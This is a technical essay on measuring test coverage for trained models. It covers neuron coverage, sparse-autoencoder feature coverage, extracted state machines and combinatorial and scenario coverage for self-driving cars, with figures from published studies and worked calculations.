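For the search experiment, Ren and colleagues took 1,000 inputs and generated 10,000 altered versions by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. Without guidance, 1,589 of these changed a model's answer. Guidance by neuron coverage produced 1,604, boundary coverage 1,815 and strong-activation coverage 1,801. With all three measures together, the number was 2,045, a gain of 4.56 percentage points over the unguided search. (The paper's introduction gives 3.35%, which does not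 match its results.)

Neuron coverage thus helped find 15 additional errors in 10,000 attempts. The combined search found 456 additional errors, but the reason is less clear. It kept inputs that raised coverage and altered them again, while the unguided search seems to have altered only the original inputs. Some of the additional errors may therefore come from inputs that had been altered more times. In a fairer comparison, the unguided search would keep the same number of altered inputs, chosen at random, and alter them again.

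Guidance also takes computing time. The combined search took about four and a half minutes for classification and over two hours for translation and summarisation. Ren and colleagues don't give a time for the unguided search, so it is unknown how many errors that search could have found in the same time.

All six models are small and old by 2026 standards. The largest dates from 2023, and people now use much larger models for open-ended work instead of a single classification task. Ren and colleagues found similar patterns in models with 110 million to 7 billion weights, which is some reason to expect the same of larger models, but nobody has yet shown it.

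### Why the link is weak

A test cannot expose a fault in a line of code that it never runs, but it can expose a problem involving a neuron that counts as uncovered, because an output below the coverage threshold can still affect the network's answer.

Covering a unit also reveals little about how it behaves on other inputs, because units often respond to several unrelated things. Harel-Canada gives the example of a unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars. If a photograph of a cat covers this unit, the coverage report gives a tester no reason to try a car. Units in a layer also work together, so an error can come from a combination of individually normal outputs.

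Results also depend on the threshold the tester chooses. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) measured neuron coverage on ten image classifiers with 5 to 54 layers. The deepest network had the highest coverage, 99.95%, at a threshold of 0.3, but the third lowest, 20.4%, at a threshold of 0.9. No principle determines which threshold separates meaningful activity from the rest, so a correlation found with one threshold may disappear with another, as it did in Harel-Canada's results.

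Measures with finer divisions avoid some of this problem, but their scores tend to rise with anything new. Random noise, a misspelling and a serious error can all push a unit's output into a range that no earlier test reached. Most new inputs are harmless, so much of the effort in searching for new ranges goes to them.

Many errors also lie in ranges that the tests have already covered. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports finding further faulty behaviour after neuron coverage had reached 100%. A covered line of software can also contain a fault, but the line does little, and a programmer can read it to see which values might make it fail. The inputs that put one unit's output in a given range may number in the millions and have nothing obvious in common.

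High neuron coverage can be a sign that the test set is biased. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* points out that a test set might activate most of a network's units because it shares the training set's biases.

### Stopping, generating and selecting tests

Teams could use neuron coverage to decide when to stop testing, to generate new tests, or to select tests from a large collection, and the evidence differs for each use.

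Neuron coverage clearly fails as a stopping rule. On one of Usman and colleagues' digit classifiers, a tenth of the standard test set reached the same coverage as the whole set. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, 5,000 inputs that BERT classified correctly were enough to reach 100% coverage at a threshold of 0.25. A team that stopped there would have seen no errors, although attacks then produced 5,000 inputs that BERT got wrong. Stricter measures don't solve this, because nobody knows what score realistic inputs could reach on them. NLC has no maximum, and Yuan and colleagues do not propose a target for it.

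The case for using coverage to generate tests is stronger. Searches guided by NLC and by a combination of three simpler measures both found more errors than an unguided search, although neither comparison controlled for the amount of work. But if a team only wants adversarial inputs, it can use an attack program directly. The attacks in Yuan and colleagues' study changed the classifiers' answers on over 98% of the images. Coverage guidance would be more useful if it found kinds of error that attacks miss. The wider range of misclassified categories on ImageNet is encouraging, but it only roughly indicates how varied the causes of the errors are.

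Using coverage to select which inputs to label has been tested least. Suppose a team has collected a million unlabelled inputs in service and can label only 5,000. Ren and colleagues suggest using coverage to choose a varied subset, and their results on variety and balance make this plausible. They did not test whether inputs chosen this way reveal more distinct problems than the same number chosen at random. Usman and colleagues' results on unaltered digit images are a reason for caution, because the more varied set had almost the same error rate as the set limited to a single digit.

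## Can interpretability supply parts of a trained model that are worth covering?

A programmer can usually tell from an unexecuted line of code which test is missing, but a tester can rarely tell this from an unactivated unit in a network, because the unit may respond to several unrelated things. *NPC* (2022), which defines a form of neuron path coverage, argues that a better criterion should be interpretable and more closely related to the network's decision logic. One way to define such a criterion is to express the network's activity in units that people can name. If no test had activated a unit for "medicine doses for children", a tester would know to write a test on that topic.

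### Rewriting a layer as a dictionary

The usual tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a small second network trained on the outputs of one layer of the first. For each token of text, the layer produces a list of numbers, x. The autoencoder turns x into a longer list, f, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild x from f:

f = σ(W₁x + b₁)
x̂ = W₂f + b₂

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies x by a matrix of weights and adds a bias, and σ replaces negative results with zero. The second line, the decoder, produces the reconstruction x̂. Each entry of f is the activation of one feature, and each feature has a direction, a fixed pattern across the layer's units that the decoder adds in proportion to the activation. The full set of features is called a dictionary. Training adjusts both matrices and biases to reduce

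‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of f)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises activity, so the autoencoder learns to describe each token with few features, and a larger λ makes it use fewer. Some versions keep the k largest activations and set the rest to zero. In one dictionary of 98,304 features for GPT-2, an average of 44 were active per token.

An example with two units shows why this can help. Suppose a layer gives these outputs for texts on three subjects:

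| Subject | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 | 0 |
| Cars | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Music | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Unit 1 is nonzero for all three concepts, so it has no sensible name. An autoencoder with three features can use the rows of the table as its directions. To calculate a feature's activation, it multiplies the layer's output by the matching row, number by number, and adds the results. A text about cats gives 1 for the cat feature and −0.5 for the other two, which the autoencoder sets to zero. Two tests, one about cats and one about cars, push both units above zero and so reach 100% neuron coverage. But they activate only two of the three features, and the third has a name, so a tester can tell which concept is missing. The method works best when few concepts are present at once. If a text were about both cats and cars and their outputs added up, both features would activate at about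 half strength.

Real features are unlabeled, so researchers usually collect the passages that activate each one most strongly and ask a language model to describe what the passages have in common.

### Counting the features that tests reach

Feature coverage is the share of features that at least one test activates. The formula is the same as for neuron coverage, with features in place of units and a feature's highest activation on any token of a test in place of a unit's output. Like neuron coverage, it depends on arbitrary settings, in this case the threshold, the layer the dictionary describes and the number of features in the dictionary. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (Joshi, Cintas and Speakman, 2026) reports 71.9% coverage for a GPT-2 dictionary of about 32,000 features and 39.1% for one of about 128,000. Coverage was lower for the larger dictionary even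 though more of its features were active, roughly 50,000 against 23,000.

Joshi and colleagues also measured how coverage grows with the number of prompts, which they sampled from Wikipedia text. Several first-layer dictionaries passed 99% coverage with a number of prompts given as "2^14 ≈ 8K", but 2^14 is 16,384 and 2^13 is 8,192, so the true number could be either. Deeper layers had lower coverage for similar numbers of prompts.

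First-layer features probably respond mostly to individual words, which would explain why ordinary text activates nearly all of them. A team could reach 99% coverage of such a layer without writing any harmful requests. Deeper layers are more interesting to test, but some of their features may be rare and others "dead", meaning they hardly ever activate. A dead feature is like unreachable code, except that a tester usually has no proof that it is unreachable.

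### Writing data for the missing features

The most developed use of feature coverage so far is in choosing training data. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, use it to find out what a training set lacks and to fill the gaps:

1. They run a large collection of relevant text through the model and list the features it activates.
2. A language model reads a summary of each feature and keeps those relevant to the task. For a detector of toxic requests, it kept a feature for questions about robbery and rejected one that responded to the word "According".
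3. They list the relevant features that the existing training set activates. Any others from step 2 are missing.
4. For each missing feature, a language model writes a few texts from the description. The autoencoder measures how strongly each text activates the feature, and the method picks one strong example and one weak one.
5. The language model sees both examples and writes more texts. The method keeps only those that activate the feature above the threshold.

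The percentage in this method is the number of relevant features that the new data activate, divided by the number that the large collection activates, which is smaller than the number of features in the whole dictionary. The table compares models trained on the resulting data with a baseline and with the best of seven other ways of generating data.

| Task and score | Baseline | Best other method | Data for missing features |
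|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic requests (area under the precision-recall curve) | 39.0% | 58.8% | 62.6% |
| Predicting which answer people prefer (accuracy) | 62.9% | 72.8% | 76.2% |
| Following instructions (win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for length) | 1.8% | 11.3% | 20.3% |

On the toxicity task, the correlation between feature coverage and the detector's score was 0.95. More coverage might have meant more data, so Li and colleagues also held the total at 200 examples and varied coverage of the missing features from 30% to 60%, 90% and 100%. The score still rose at each step. For instruction following, 2,000 examples gave a win rate comparable to an earlier method's with 300,000.

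These are good results for training, but they do not show that feature coverage finds faults. A training example about robbery can improve a detector that already handles most questions about robbery, but a test about robbery exposes a fault only if the detector gets it wrong. Li and colleagues did not compare tests that activate missing features with an equal number of other tests. Their coverage model is only partly derived from the network, because step 2 relies on somebody's idea of the task. A dictionary for one layer may also be too narrow for complicated reasoning, which can depend on several layers together. Li and colleagues cite preliminary results on mathematics and programming as a sign of this.

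### Gaps in published tests

Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, 2025) apply the idea to tests. They ran ten standard benchmarks through Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and recorded each feature's average activation per token. Nine of the benchmarks each missed at least 30% of the features. Together, the ten missed only 314 features, about 1%. The missed features included "The assistant explaining why it needs more information" and "Regulatory classification and compliance requirements".

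A benchmark of arithmetic problems doesn't need to cover football, so most of the features a benchmark misses don't matter. A language model judged between 4.9% and 34.5% of the features in the Llama dictionary to be relevant, depending on the benchmark. Bohacek and colleagues therefore used a language model to pick out the missing features that seemed relevant to each benchmark. AGI Eval, a reasoning benchmark, lacked the feature "The need for thorough and objective assessment of evidence".

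One of their findings can be checked without trusting the dictionary. They found that compilers and computer security were among the least represented subjects in SWE-Bench, which asks models to fix problems in real software. The benchmark draws on twelve projects, none of which is a compiler or a security tool. The method therefore found a real gap, though a reader could also have found it from the list of projects.

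Bohacek and colleagues suggest writing new questions for underrepresented features, but did not test whether such questions expose more errors. They calculated how well the model performed on items that activated each feature, and found low scores for features about politely rejecting requests. They caution that a low score may only mean the feature tends to be active on difficult questions.

### Covering an extracted state machine

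Recurrent networks offer another kind of readable part. A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries forward a list of numbers, its hidden state, which summarises the sequence so far. Researchers can group similar hidden states, treat each group as one state of a state machine, and then measure state and transition coverage much as chip engineers do.

An earlier tool, DeepStellar, reduces the hidden states to fewer dimensions and divides them with a regular grid. Golshanrad and Faghih (2024), in *DeepCover*, object that a fixed grid can lose patterns in the data. They instead use k-means, a clustering algorithm that places a chosen number of centres close to the training data's hidden states. They score the clustering by the share of inputs' final hidden states that have the most common predicted label in their cluster. In their illustration, one grouping scores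 5/7 and a better one 7/7.

Several of the coverage criteria concern where a test ends. One is the share of clusters where a test ended but no training input did. Another counts new states, which arise when a test ends too far from every known cluster. In experiments on handwritten digits and eight spoken commands, the network's accuracy in covered areas differed significantly from its overall accuracy. The clusters are therefore related to errors, a link that many neuron coverage measures have not shown, but the networks were small and the tasks were simple.

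Suppose a recurrent network learned to imitate the control logic of the eight-entry queue. Its clusters might correspond to "empty", "partly full" and "full", and a tester could then understand what any uncovered state or transition represented. But if the training sequences never included a ninth write, the network might have no state for refusing it, and the extracted machine would lack that state too. The method also doesn't carry over directly to current language models. Most of them are transformers, which attend to earlier tokens instead of compressing them into one fixed-size hidden state.

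### The list changes with the dictionary

A layer has no single set of features in the way that a program has a single set of lines. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and shape. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, because training favours fewer active features and a blue square then needs one instead of two. Tests with a blue square, a red circle and a green triangle would cover all six features in the small dictionary but only three of the nine in the large one.

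Neither figure is wrong. The second resembles a cross-product model, which an engineer might well prefer. But an engineer crosses attributes because their combinations matter, whereas here the penalty on activity determines which attributes are crossed.

Real dictionaries show the same pattern. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of a large GPT-2 dictionary and found that many features were combinations. A feature for Albert Einstein, for example, split into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. Small dictionaries have the opposite problem, which is that they miss features. In a dictionary of 1,536 features, 657 had no close match in a dictionary half that size, including a feature for the phrase "make sure". Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing one that suits the task. They studied only two fairly small models,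 so larger ones might differ, but their results give no reason to expect that a big enough dictionary would produce one correct list of features.

Dictionary design matters as well as size. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) reports that each type of autoencoder makes implicit assumptions about how concepts are arranged, and systematically misses concepts that don't fit them. When Bohacek and colleagues repeated their analysis with a dictionary from another model, the results agreed on broad themes but not feature by feature. A theme that is missing under several dictionaries is therefore better evidence of a gap than any single feature that isn't covered, and a target percentage of features covered would mean little.

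### Features that stay silent

A hole is misleading if the tests contain the concept but its feature doesn't respond. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) measured how often this happens. For each feature, the researchers gave a language model 15 passages that activated the feature, asked for ten similar ones and counted how many of the new passages activated the feature. Of 1,347 features that scored well on interpretability, 82 responded to at most half of the new passages, and 23 responded to at most a fifth.

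Human judges rated some of the new passages that had failed to activate the feature, to check whether they were poor imitations. They found 79% of these indistinguishable from the originals, close to the 83% for passages that did activate it. Average sensitivity was 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features but only 0.85–0.87 with a million, so moving to a larger dictionary to catch more concepts also produces more false holes.

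One known cause is absorption, in which a general feature, such as one for mathematics, can stay inactive when a more specific one, such as algebra, is active. A test set full of algebra could then appear to contain no mathematics. For this reason, in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) warn against assuming that information is absent because its feature is inactive.

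The figures from Tian and colleagues, which exclude features with fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens, may be optimistic when applied to coverage, because rare features are the most likely to be coverage holes.

Features can also count as covered too easily. Joshi and colleagues show a GPT-2 feature that responds to fish-spawning areas, transmission lines, alimony payments and alarm clocks. A test about any one of these covers the feature, even if no test involves the other three.

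If a tester already knows which concept to look for, simpler methods may be better. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, built classifiers for 113 tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. Adding classifiers based on sparse autoencoder features to ordinary ones did not improve average performance. *Position* (2025) argues that such negative results concern known concepts, and that sparse autoencoders are more useful for discovering unknown ones. Finding coverage holes partly involves such discovery, since the aim is to notice a subject that nobody thought to test. If this is right, feature coverage is more promising as a source of test ideas than as a measure of whether a named requirement has been tested.

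### Activity that no feature explains

The reconstruction x̂ never matches x exactly, and the remainder has no feature and hence no coverage point. Some of it may belong to concepts that a larger dictionary would include, and some may not fit the method at all. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) separates the remainder into a part that a linear formula can predict from x and a part that it can't. New autoencoders trained on the second part reconstructed it less accurately and produced less interpretable features. If an unwanted response depended on the remainder, tests could cover every feature in the dictionary without triggering that response.

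A tester could at least look for tests with an unusually large remainder. But *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) points out that the remainder does not distinguish one kind of rare feature from another, so a large remainder would show that something was missing but not what it was.

The dictionary also depends on its own training data, and standard training favours frequent concepts. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), very few of the photographs showed birds with purple underparts, and the dictionary had no dedicated feature for them. A dictionary can sometimes still detect a concept that was absent from its training data. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes a dictionary trained without any pictures of tench, a kind of fish. Its features detected tench less accurately than when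 the pictures were included, but still reasonably well, perhaps because tench resemble other things in the data.

*Decoding Dark Matter* shows that specialised training can improve the coverage of rare concepts, but somebody first has to decide which rare concepts matter and collect text about them. That decision resembles writing a specification. A dictionary trained on general web text may have thousands of features for sport and none for a rare type of dangerous request, and feature coverage would not reveal the imbalance.

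### What a perfect dictionary would leave undone

If researchers solved all these problems and produced a dictionary with one reliable, correctly named feature for every concept in a model, it would help most with finding unintended functions. For example, training might give an aircraft's landing aid a feature for an unusual marking beside the runway. If no test activated that feature, it would appear as a coverage hole, and an engineer could ask why the model had it, as with the queue's leftover debugging command. The engineer might still miss a response that depended on an unusual combination of ordinary features.

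Faults of omission would mostly remain, because a list of the model's features can't include what the model never learned. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their method. With a perfect dictionary, an engineer could check whether the model had a feature for each concept in the specification. With today's dictionaries, a missing feature proves little, because the model may represent birds with purple underparts even if the dictionary has no feature for them. Either way, the check could not find a requirement that nobody had written into the specification.

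A model can also have all the relevant concepts but lack the rule that connects them. Suppose a medical assistant must ask for a child's weight before suggesting a dose. The model may have features for children, weight and doses, and ordinary questions may activate all three. If it never learned to ask, all three features are covered but the required behaviour is missing. Finding that fault requires a test in which a parent leaves out the weight, and a checker that detects that the model didn't ask for it.

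## How is functional coverage built for a model that perceives or drives?

A list drawn from a model's own units or features can't include a behaviour the model never learned, so a team looking for such gaps needs another source. For a self-driving car, engineers usually start with the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the car should work, and turn those conditions into coverage points.

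### From a domain to a list of combinations

A driving domain has stationary elements such as road types and signs, transient ones such as weather and light, and moving ones such as pedestrians. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) describes taxonomies that arrange these elements as a tree, with general concepts at the top and specific ones below. One branch might run from weather through rain to heavy rain. The team decides how far down each branch to go, and the items at that level become the values of an attribute.

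The same attributes can describe the data. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) recommends mapping the domain to a full list of attributes and using them to specify which samples to collect. *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (2021) adds that teams should be able to trace both training and test sets to the domain, but acknowledges that it is hard to determine how much data is enough.

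Suppose a team settles on five attributes:

| Attribute | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Clear, overcast, light rain, heavy rain, fog, snow | 6 |
| Road type | Motorway, country road, town street, junction, roundabout | 5 |
| Light | Daylight, low sun, night with street lamps, night without | 4 |
| Manoeuvre | Keep lane, change lane, overtake, turn left, turn right, merge, U-turn, emergency stop | 8 |
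| Other road user | Car, lorry, bus, motorcycle, bicycle, adult on foot, child on foot, wheelchair user, animal, emergency vehicle | 10 |

There are 6 × 5 × 4 × 8 × 10 = 9,600 combinations. As with chips, this is a cross-product model, and the next step is to remove the illegal combinations. If the car's software rules out U-turns on motorways, for example, 240 combinations are removed.

Traffic law is a poor guide to which other combinations to remove. Pedestrians are banned from motorways, but people walk on them after a breakdown. Excluding adults on foot from motorways would delete 192 combinations, some of them among the most dangerous in the model. In the IBM mainframe unit, the hardware made most combinations impossible, but traffic law can't do that because people can break it.

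Car makers often organise such lists with the classification tree method, which divides the possible inputs into branches. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that tree-like structures are too limited for such a complex domain and proposes modelling it with probabilities. A plain list gives the combination of fog and an emergency vehicle the same weight as daylight and a car, although the second combination is far more common.

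### Covering pairs of values

A simulator could run 9,600 tests, but a test track could not, and a sixth attribute with four values would raise the number to 38,400. Combinatorial coverage reduces the list by counting combinations of only a few values at a time. For pairs, the number of coverage points is the sum of the products for each two attributes:

30 + 24 + 48 + 60 + 20 + 40 + 50 + 32 + 40 + 80 = 424

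The first term is 6 weather conditions × 5 road types, and the last is 8 manoeuvres × 10 road users. Each test covers ten pairs of values, one for each pair of attributes. But a test includes only one of the 80 pairings of manoeuvre and road user, so covering all the pairs takes at least 80 tests. The same reasoning gives a minimum number of tests for larger combinations.

| Values taken together | Coverage points | Minimum number of tests |
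|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 10 |
| 2 | 424 | 80 |
| 3 | 2,652 | 480 |
| 4 | 8,080 | 2,400 |
| 5 | 9,600 | 9,600 |

The case for stopping at two or three comes from ordinary software. *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites studies in which one or two parameters caused most failures and progressively fewer involved three or more.

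Kuhn and colleagues also found that experienced engineers' tests miss some combinations. A set of nearly 7,500 tests for NASA spacecraft software did not cover every pair. Tests that engineers wrote by hand at Bombardier Transportation, a train maker, covered on average 78.6% of pairs, 57% of triples and 13% of six-way combinations.

Covering combinations of two or three values may not be enough for a trained model. In *Assured Autonomy*, Kuhn describes two failures in self-driving cars. In one, a camera failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky, a combination of two factors. In the other, sensors missed signs, lane markings and pedestrians because of rain, the angle of the car and the direction of the sun. A test set that covered every pair of values could easily miss the second failure. Failures in written software tend to involve few parameters partly because programmers write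 conditions with few terms, whereas a network adds up the influence of many inputs at once.

How many values to combine is therefore a judgement. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports the criticism that combinatorial testing and similar methods have no systematic way to determine what level of coverage is meaningful. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes one compromise, k-projection coverage, which uses expert knowledge to limit the number of combinations.

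### Comparing training data with test data

The same counts can show whether a model will meet combinations in service that were absent from its training. Let Aₜ be the set of t-way combinations in the training data and Bₜ the set in the test data. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) defines the difference as

difference = |Bₜ \ Aₜ| / |Bₜ|

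which is the share of the test combinations that never occur in training. It is 0 if training included all of them and 1 if it included none.

Kuhn applies this to satellite images in which a model had to detect aircraft. The data included 21,151 images from Southern California and 10,849 from Northern California, each described by 12 features with three ranges of values. A model trained on the larger, southern set did worse on the northern images, but a model trained on the northern set did not do worse on the southern images.

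The pairs of feature values may explain the result. Of the pairs in the northern images, 12% never occurred in the southern ones, while only 2% of the southern pairs were missing from the north. The northern set therefore contained about 11% more distinct pairs, although it had half as many images. Kuhn gave this explanation after the result was known, and it rests on a single comparison, so it shows that the measure is plausible but not that it can predict a drop in accuracy.

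*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) uses combinatorial coverage to choose data from the MNIST handwritten digits. It reports that this method can select test sets that are hard for a model and training sets that make a model more robust.

A combination counts as covered once it occurs. This works for ordinary software, where a combination that triggers a fault usually does so every time. A trained model, however, learns from repetition, as Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out, so one image of a snowy night among 100,000 may have almost no effect on it. They therefore measured how often each combination appeared in a training set and tested how uneven frequencies affected several classical machine learning methods. Unevenness sometimes reduced performance and sometimes improved it. Standard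 measures of feature importance did not predict which would happen, and adding data did not always remove the effect. A team can use frequencies to find underrepresented combinations, but it still has to test the model on them.

### What the automotive standards ask for

Several international standards supply parts of this process. ISO 34503 (2023) gives a taxonomy of operating conditions, and Ünal and colleagues took much of their list from it. ISO 34505 (2025) covers evaluating scenarios and generating test cases.

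ISO 21448 (2022) covers "safety of the intended functionality", which means safety from hazards that arise even though no part has broken, such as a camera system missing a cyclist in low sun. The standard divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers evaluate the known hazardous scenarios, look for unknown ones, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends this work to AI components in road vehicles and includes guidance on training and test data. Draft guidance for aviation has similar data requirements.

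A coverage model can have points only for scenarios that somebody knows about. Two measures address this problem, and *What Did I Learn?* (2025) attributes both to de Gelder and colleagues. Type I coverage, the usual kind, measures how much of the operational design domain a set of recorded scenarios includes. Type II coverage measures how much of the recorded driving fits into the team's catalogue of scenario categories. If 3% of the driving fits no category, the catalogue is incomplete, and an engineer can watch those recordings to find out what to add.

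Functional coverage in chips has no routine equivalent of Type II, because nobody can record how people use a chip before it exists. The measure still depends on how the categories are defined, since a category such as "another vehicle nearby" would fit almost any recording and hide whatever was unusual about it.

### Scenarios in simulation

Driving also involves sequences of events, such as another car cutting in and then braking. An engineer can easily write "truck approaches from the left while a pedestrian starts to cross", but producing camera and radar data that match is hard, as Foretellix's *Verification challenges of autonomous systems* points out. Most scenario coverage therefore comes from simulators.

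*WM-Cov* (2026) describes each simulated drive along six dimensions: operating conditions, interaction with other road users, level of risk, the car's behaviour, the type of failure, and whether the drive is valid as test evidence. The score combines the coverage of each dimension, Cov_d, with the coverage of selected pairs, Cov_pair:

coverage = α × Σ w_d × Cov_d + (1 − α) × Cov_pair

The weights w_d add up to 1, and α sets the balance between single values and pairs. For the five attributes above, ten well-chosen tests could include all 33 values but at most 100 of the 424 pairs, or 24%. Those tests would score 62% with α = 0.5 and 92% with α = 0.9, so a reader needs the separate coverage of values and pairs as well as the combined score.

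If coverage includes the type of failure, a safer car may get a lower score from the same tests, because a car that never leaves the road can't cover the point "left the road".

### Situation coverage and an experiment

*Situation coverage* (Alexander, Hawkins and Rae, 2015) proposes a coverage measure for robots that must handle whatever they encounter. In one example, a delivery robot swerves off an icy road to avoid a crash. It expects grass, but the verge is covered in snow, and the robot slides towards a group of children. If snow isn't in the code or the requirements, measuring coverage of either won't reveal the problem.

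One proposal is to list what a robot's environment can contain, such as terrain, weather and other road users, and test combinations of these. Writing the list may remind testers of conditions they would otherwise overlook, such as snow. Its proponents also argue that testers are less likely to repeat the designers' mistakes, because they describe the world instead of the robot's intended behaviour.

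Alexander and colleagues distinguish macro coverage, which counts a parked car if it is on the map, from micro coverage, which counts the car only if the robot has to go round it during the run. Macro coverage is easier to plan, but the robot may take another road and never meet the car.

Hawkins and Alexander (2019), in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, tried the method on a simple car that had to find a target on a randomly generated road map without having an accident. They described each map by the target's distances from the previous junction, the nearest obstacle, and the car's starting position. Each of these three distances had six levels, which gave 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 coverage points.

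Their program generated 20,000 maps and ran a map only if that map reached a new coverage point, a technique borrowed from chip verification. A second program had the same computing time and ran every map it generated. Both programs ran each map seven times, with a different fault in the car's software each time, such as a shorter range when scanning for road markings. The table gives averages over five repetitions.

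| Result | Guided by coverage | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Maps run | About 170 | 218 |
| Coverage | About 80% | 36% |
| Different faults found | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Faults found per map | 5.05 | 4.50 |
| Maps that revealed all seven faults | About 27% | About 20% |

Guidance more than doubled coverage but raised the number of faults found per map by only 12%. The random program detected faults more often in total because it ran more maps. Guidance helped most with two faults that affected overtaking, raising the share of runs that found them by 16 percentage points. Hawkins and Alexander think this was because longer routes gave the car more opportunities to overtake. In another set of runs, with coverage between 37% and 68%, coverage accounted for only 17% of the variation in how often tests found faults.

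The experiment was a weak test of the idea. Hawkins and Alexander chose the seven faults because they were easy to trigger, so random tests could find them without much difficulty. The car also had accidents in about a third of runs with no added fault, and some of these accidents counted as detections. The three distances leave out the weather and what other cars were doing. But later work on a simulated car at a junction, with varied environmental conditions, also found no advantage over random tests. Filling a grid seems to help only if its attributes are closely related to how the system fails.

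### Assigning a recording to a coverage point

In a simulated drive, the weather is known because the simulator created it. For a recording of a real road, a person or another model has to decide which coverage points it belongs to, and either may be wrong. Chip verification doesn't require this judgment, because a chip simulator reads signal values directly.

*SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) uses 90,000 scenes, each 5 to 15 seconds long, from the vehicles of the self-driving company Nuro. Its coverage points are 68 types of conflict, such as another vehicle turning across the car's path, taken from a study of human drivers. A person takes 10 to 15 minutes to label a scene, so labelling them all by hand would take at least 15,000 hours.

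A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, was trained to do the labelling and took 69 seconds per scene. SCOUT, a much smaller model trained to imitate it using data that the car's own software had already computed, took seven seconds.

The vision-language model got all 68 labels right in 76.2% of the 2,000 test scenes. It averaged 0.84, and SCOUT 0.80, on a score that combines missed conflicts and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. Most of the reference labels came from an automated tool designed by experts, so these figures partly measure agreement with that tool.

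Labelling errors matter most for rare points. Suppose a type of conflict occurs in nine of the 90,000 scenes, and the labelling model wrongly assigns it to 0.1% of the others. That adds about 90 false examples to the nine real ones. Even with no real examples, the coverage report would show the point as covered about 90 times. A person can catch this by checking the scenes assigned to each rare point, which takes far less time than labelling everything.

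Ünal and colleagues tested labelling on a finer list of 232 concepts, including road markings, signs, weather and damaged surfaces, with ten images of each. OpenAI's GPT-4o identified the intended concept in 40% of images when the prompt simply listed all the concepts. With separate prompts for five areas of expertise and instructions to reason step by step, it reached 73%, as did Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

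Changing the wording of a prompt could therefore produce quite different coverage figures from the same recordings. Each image had only one reference label, so the experiment measured missed concepts but not false alarms. Ünal and colleagues consider 73% too low for a car to rely on while driving, but useful for checking routes and data in advance with human supervision. Both models are old by late 2026, and newer ones may do better.

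### How many passes does a coverage point need?

Counting a coverage point as exercised after one test is useful only if that test is informative about the other situations the point covers. Alexander and colleagues call this the uniformity hypothesis, the assumption that the system behaves the same way, or at least fails the same way, in all situations that share a coverage point.

We have little reason to assume this about a trained model. The point "light rain, junction, night with street lamps, turn left, bicycle" includes cyclists in dark and bright clothing, at every distance, with many patterns of reflection on the road. The car might handle one of these cyclists and miss another.

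A team can instead treat each coverage point as a population and sample from it. If the car fails in a share p of the situations at a point, the probability that it passes n randomly chosen tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on p with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 passes and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%. Doing this for every combination in the example would take 9,600 × 300 = 2.88 million tests. But a car that failed in 1% of left turns would be far too dangerous. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 passes per combination, or 288 million in total.

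Even 2.88 million passes would leave some doubt. If the true failure rate were 1% everywhere, each point would have a 4.9% chance of passing all 300 tests by luck, so about 470 of the 9,600 points would look acceptable.

Testing pairs takes far fewer tests. Running 300 tests for each of the 80 pairings of manoeuvre and road user takes 24,000 tests, and choosing the other values at random gives most of the remaining pairs at least 300 each. But the 1% limit then applies only to the average failure rate for each pair. Low sun, a junction and a bicycle occur together in about one test in 200. If the car failed every time all three were present, it would fail in only a tenth of the tests with low sun and a junction. Those failures would show up, but failures that occur only when four or five attributes are combined could go unnoticed.

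Another way to reduce the number of tests is to assume that similar situations give similar results. Yildiz and colleagues describe GUARD, a method that uses a statistical model to predict results between tested scenarios, so it doesn't need to divide the attributes into separate values. Fewer tests are enough only if the assumption holds, and a network that suddenly changes its answer between two similar scenes would violate it.

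### When the model relies on something else

The attributes in a coverage model are the ones that people consider important, but the trained model may depend on others. An early Foretellix post gives the example of a wild bird classifier. People might describe a Laysan albatross by its large wingspan, hooked yellow beak and white belly, but the classifier might recognise it by the water in the background. A coverage model of wings, beaks and bellies could reach 100% even if no photograph showed an albatross over land.

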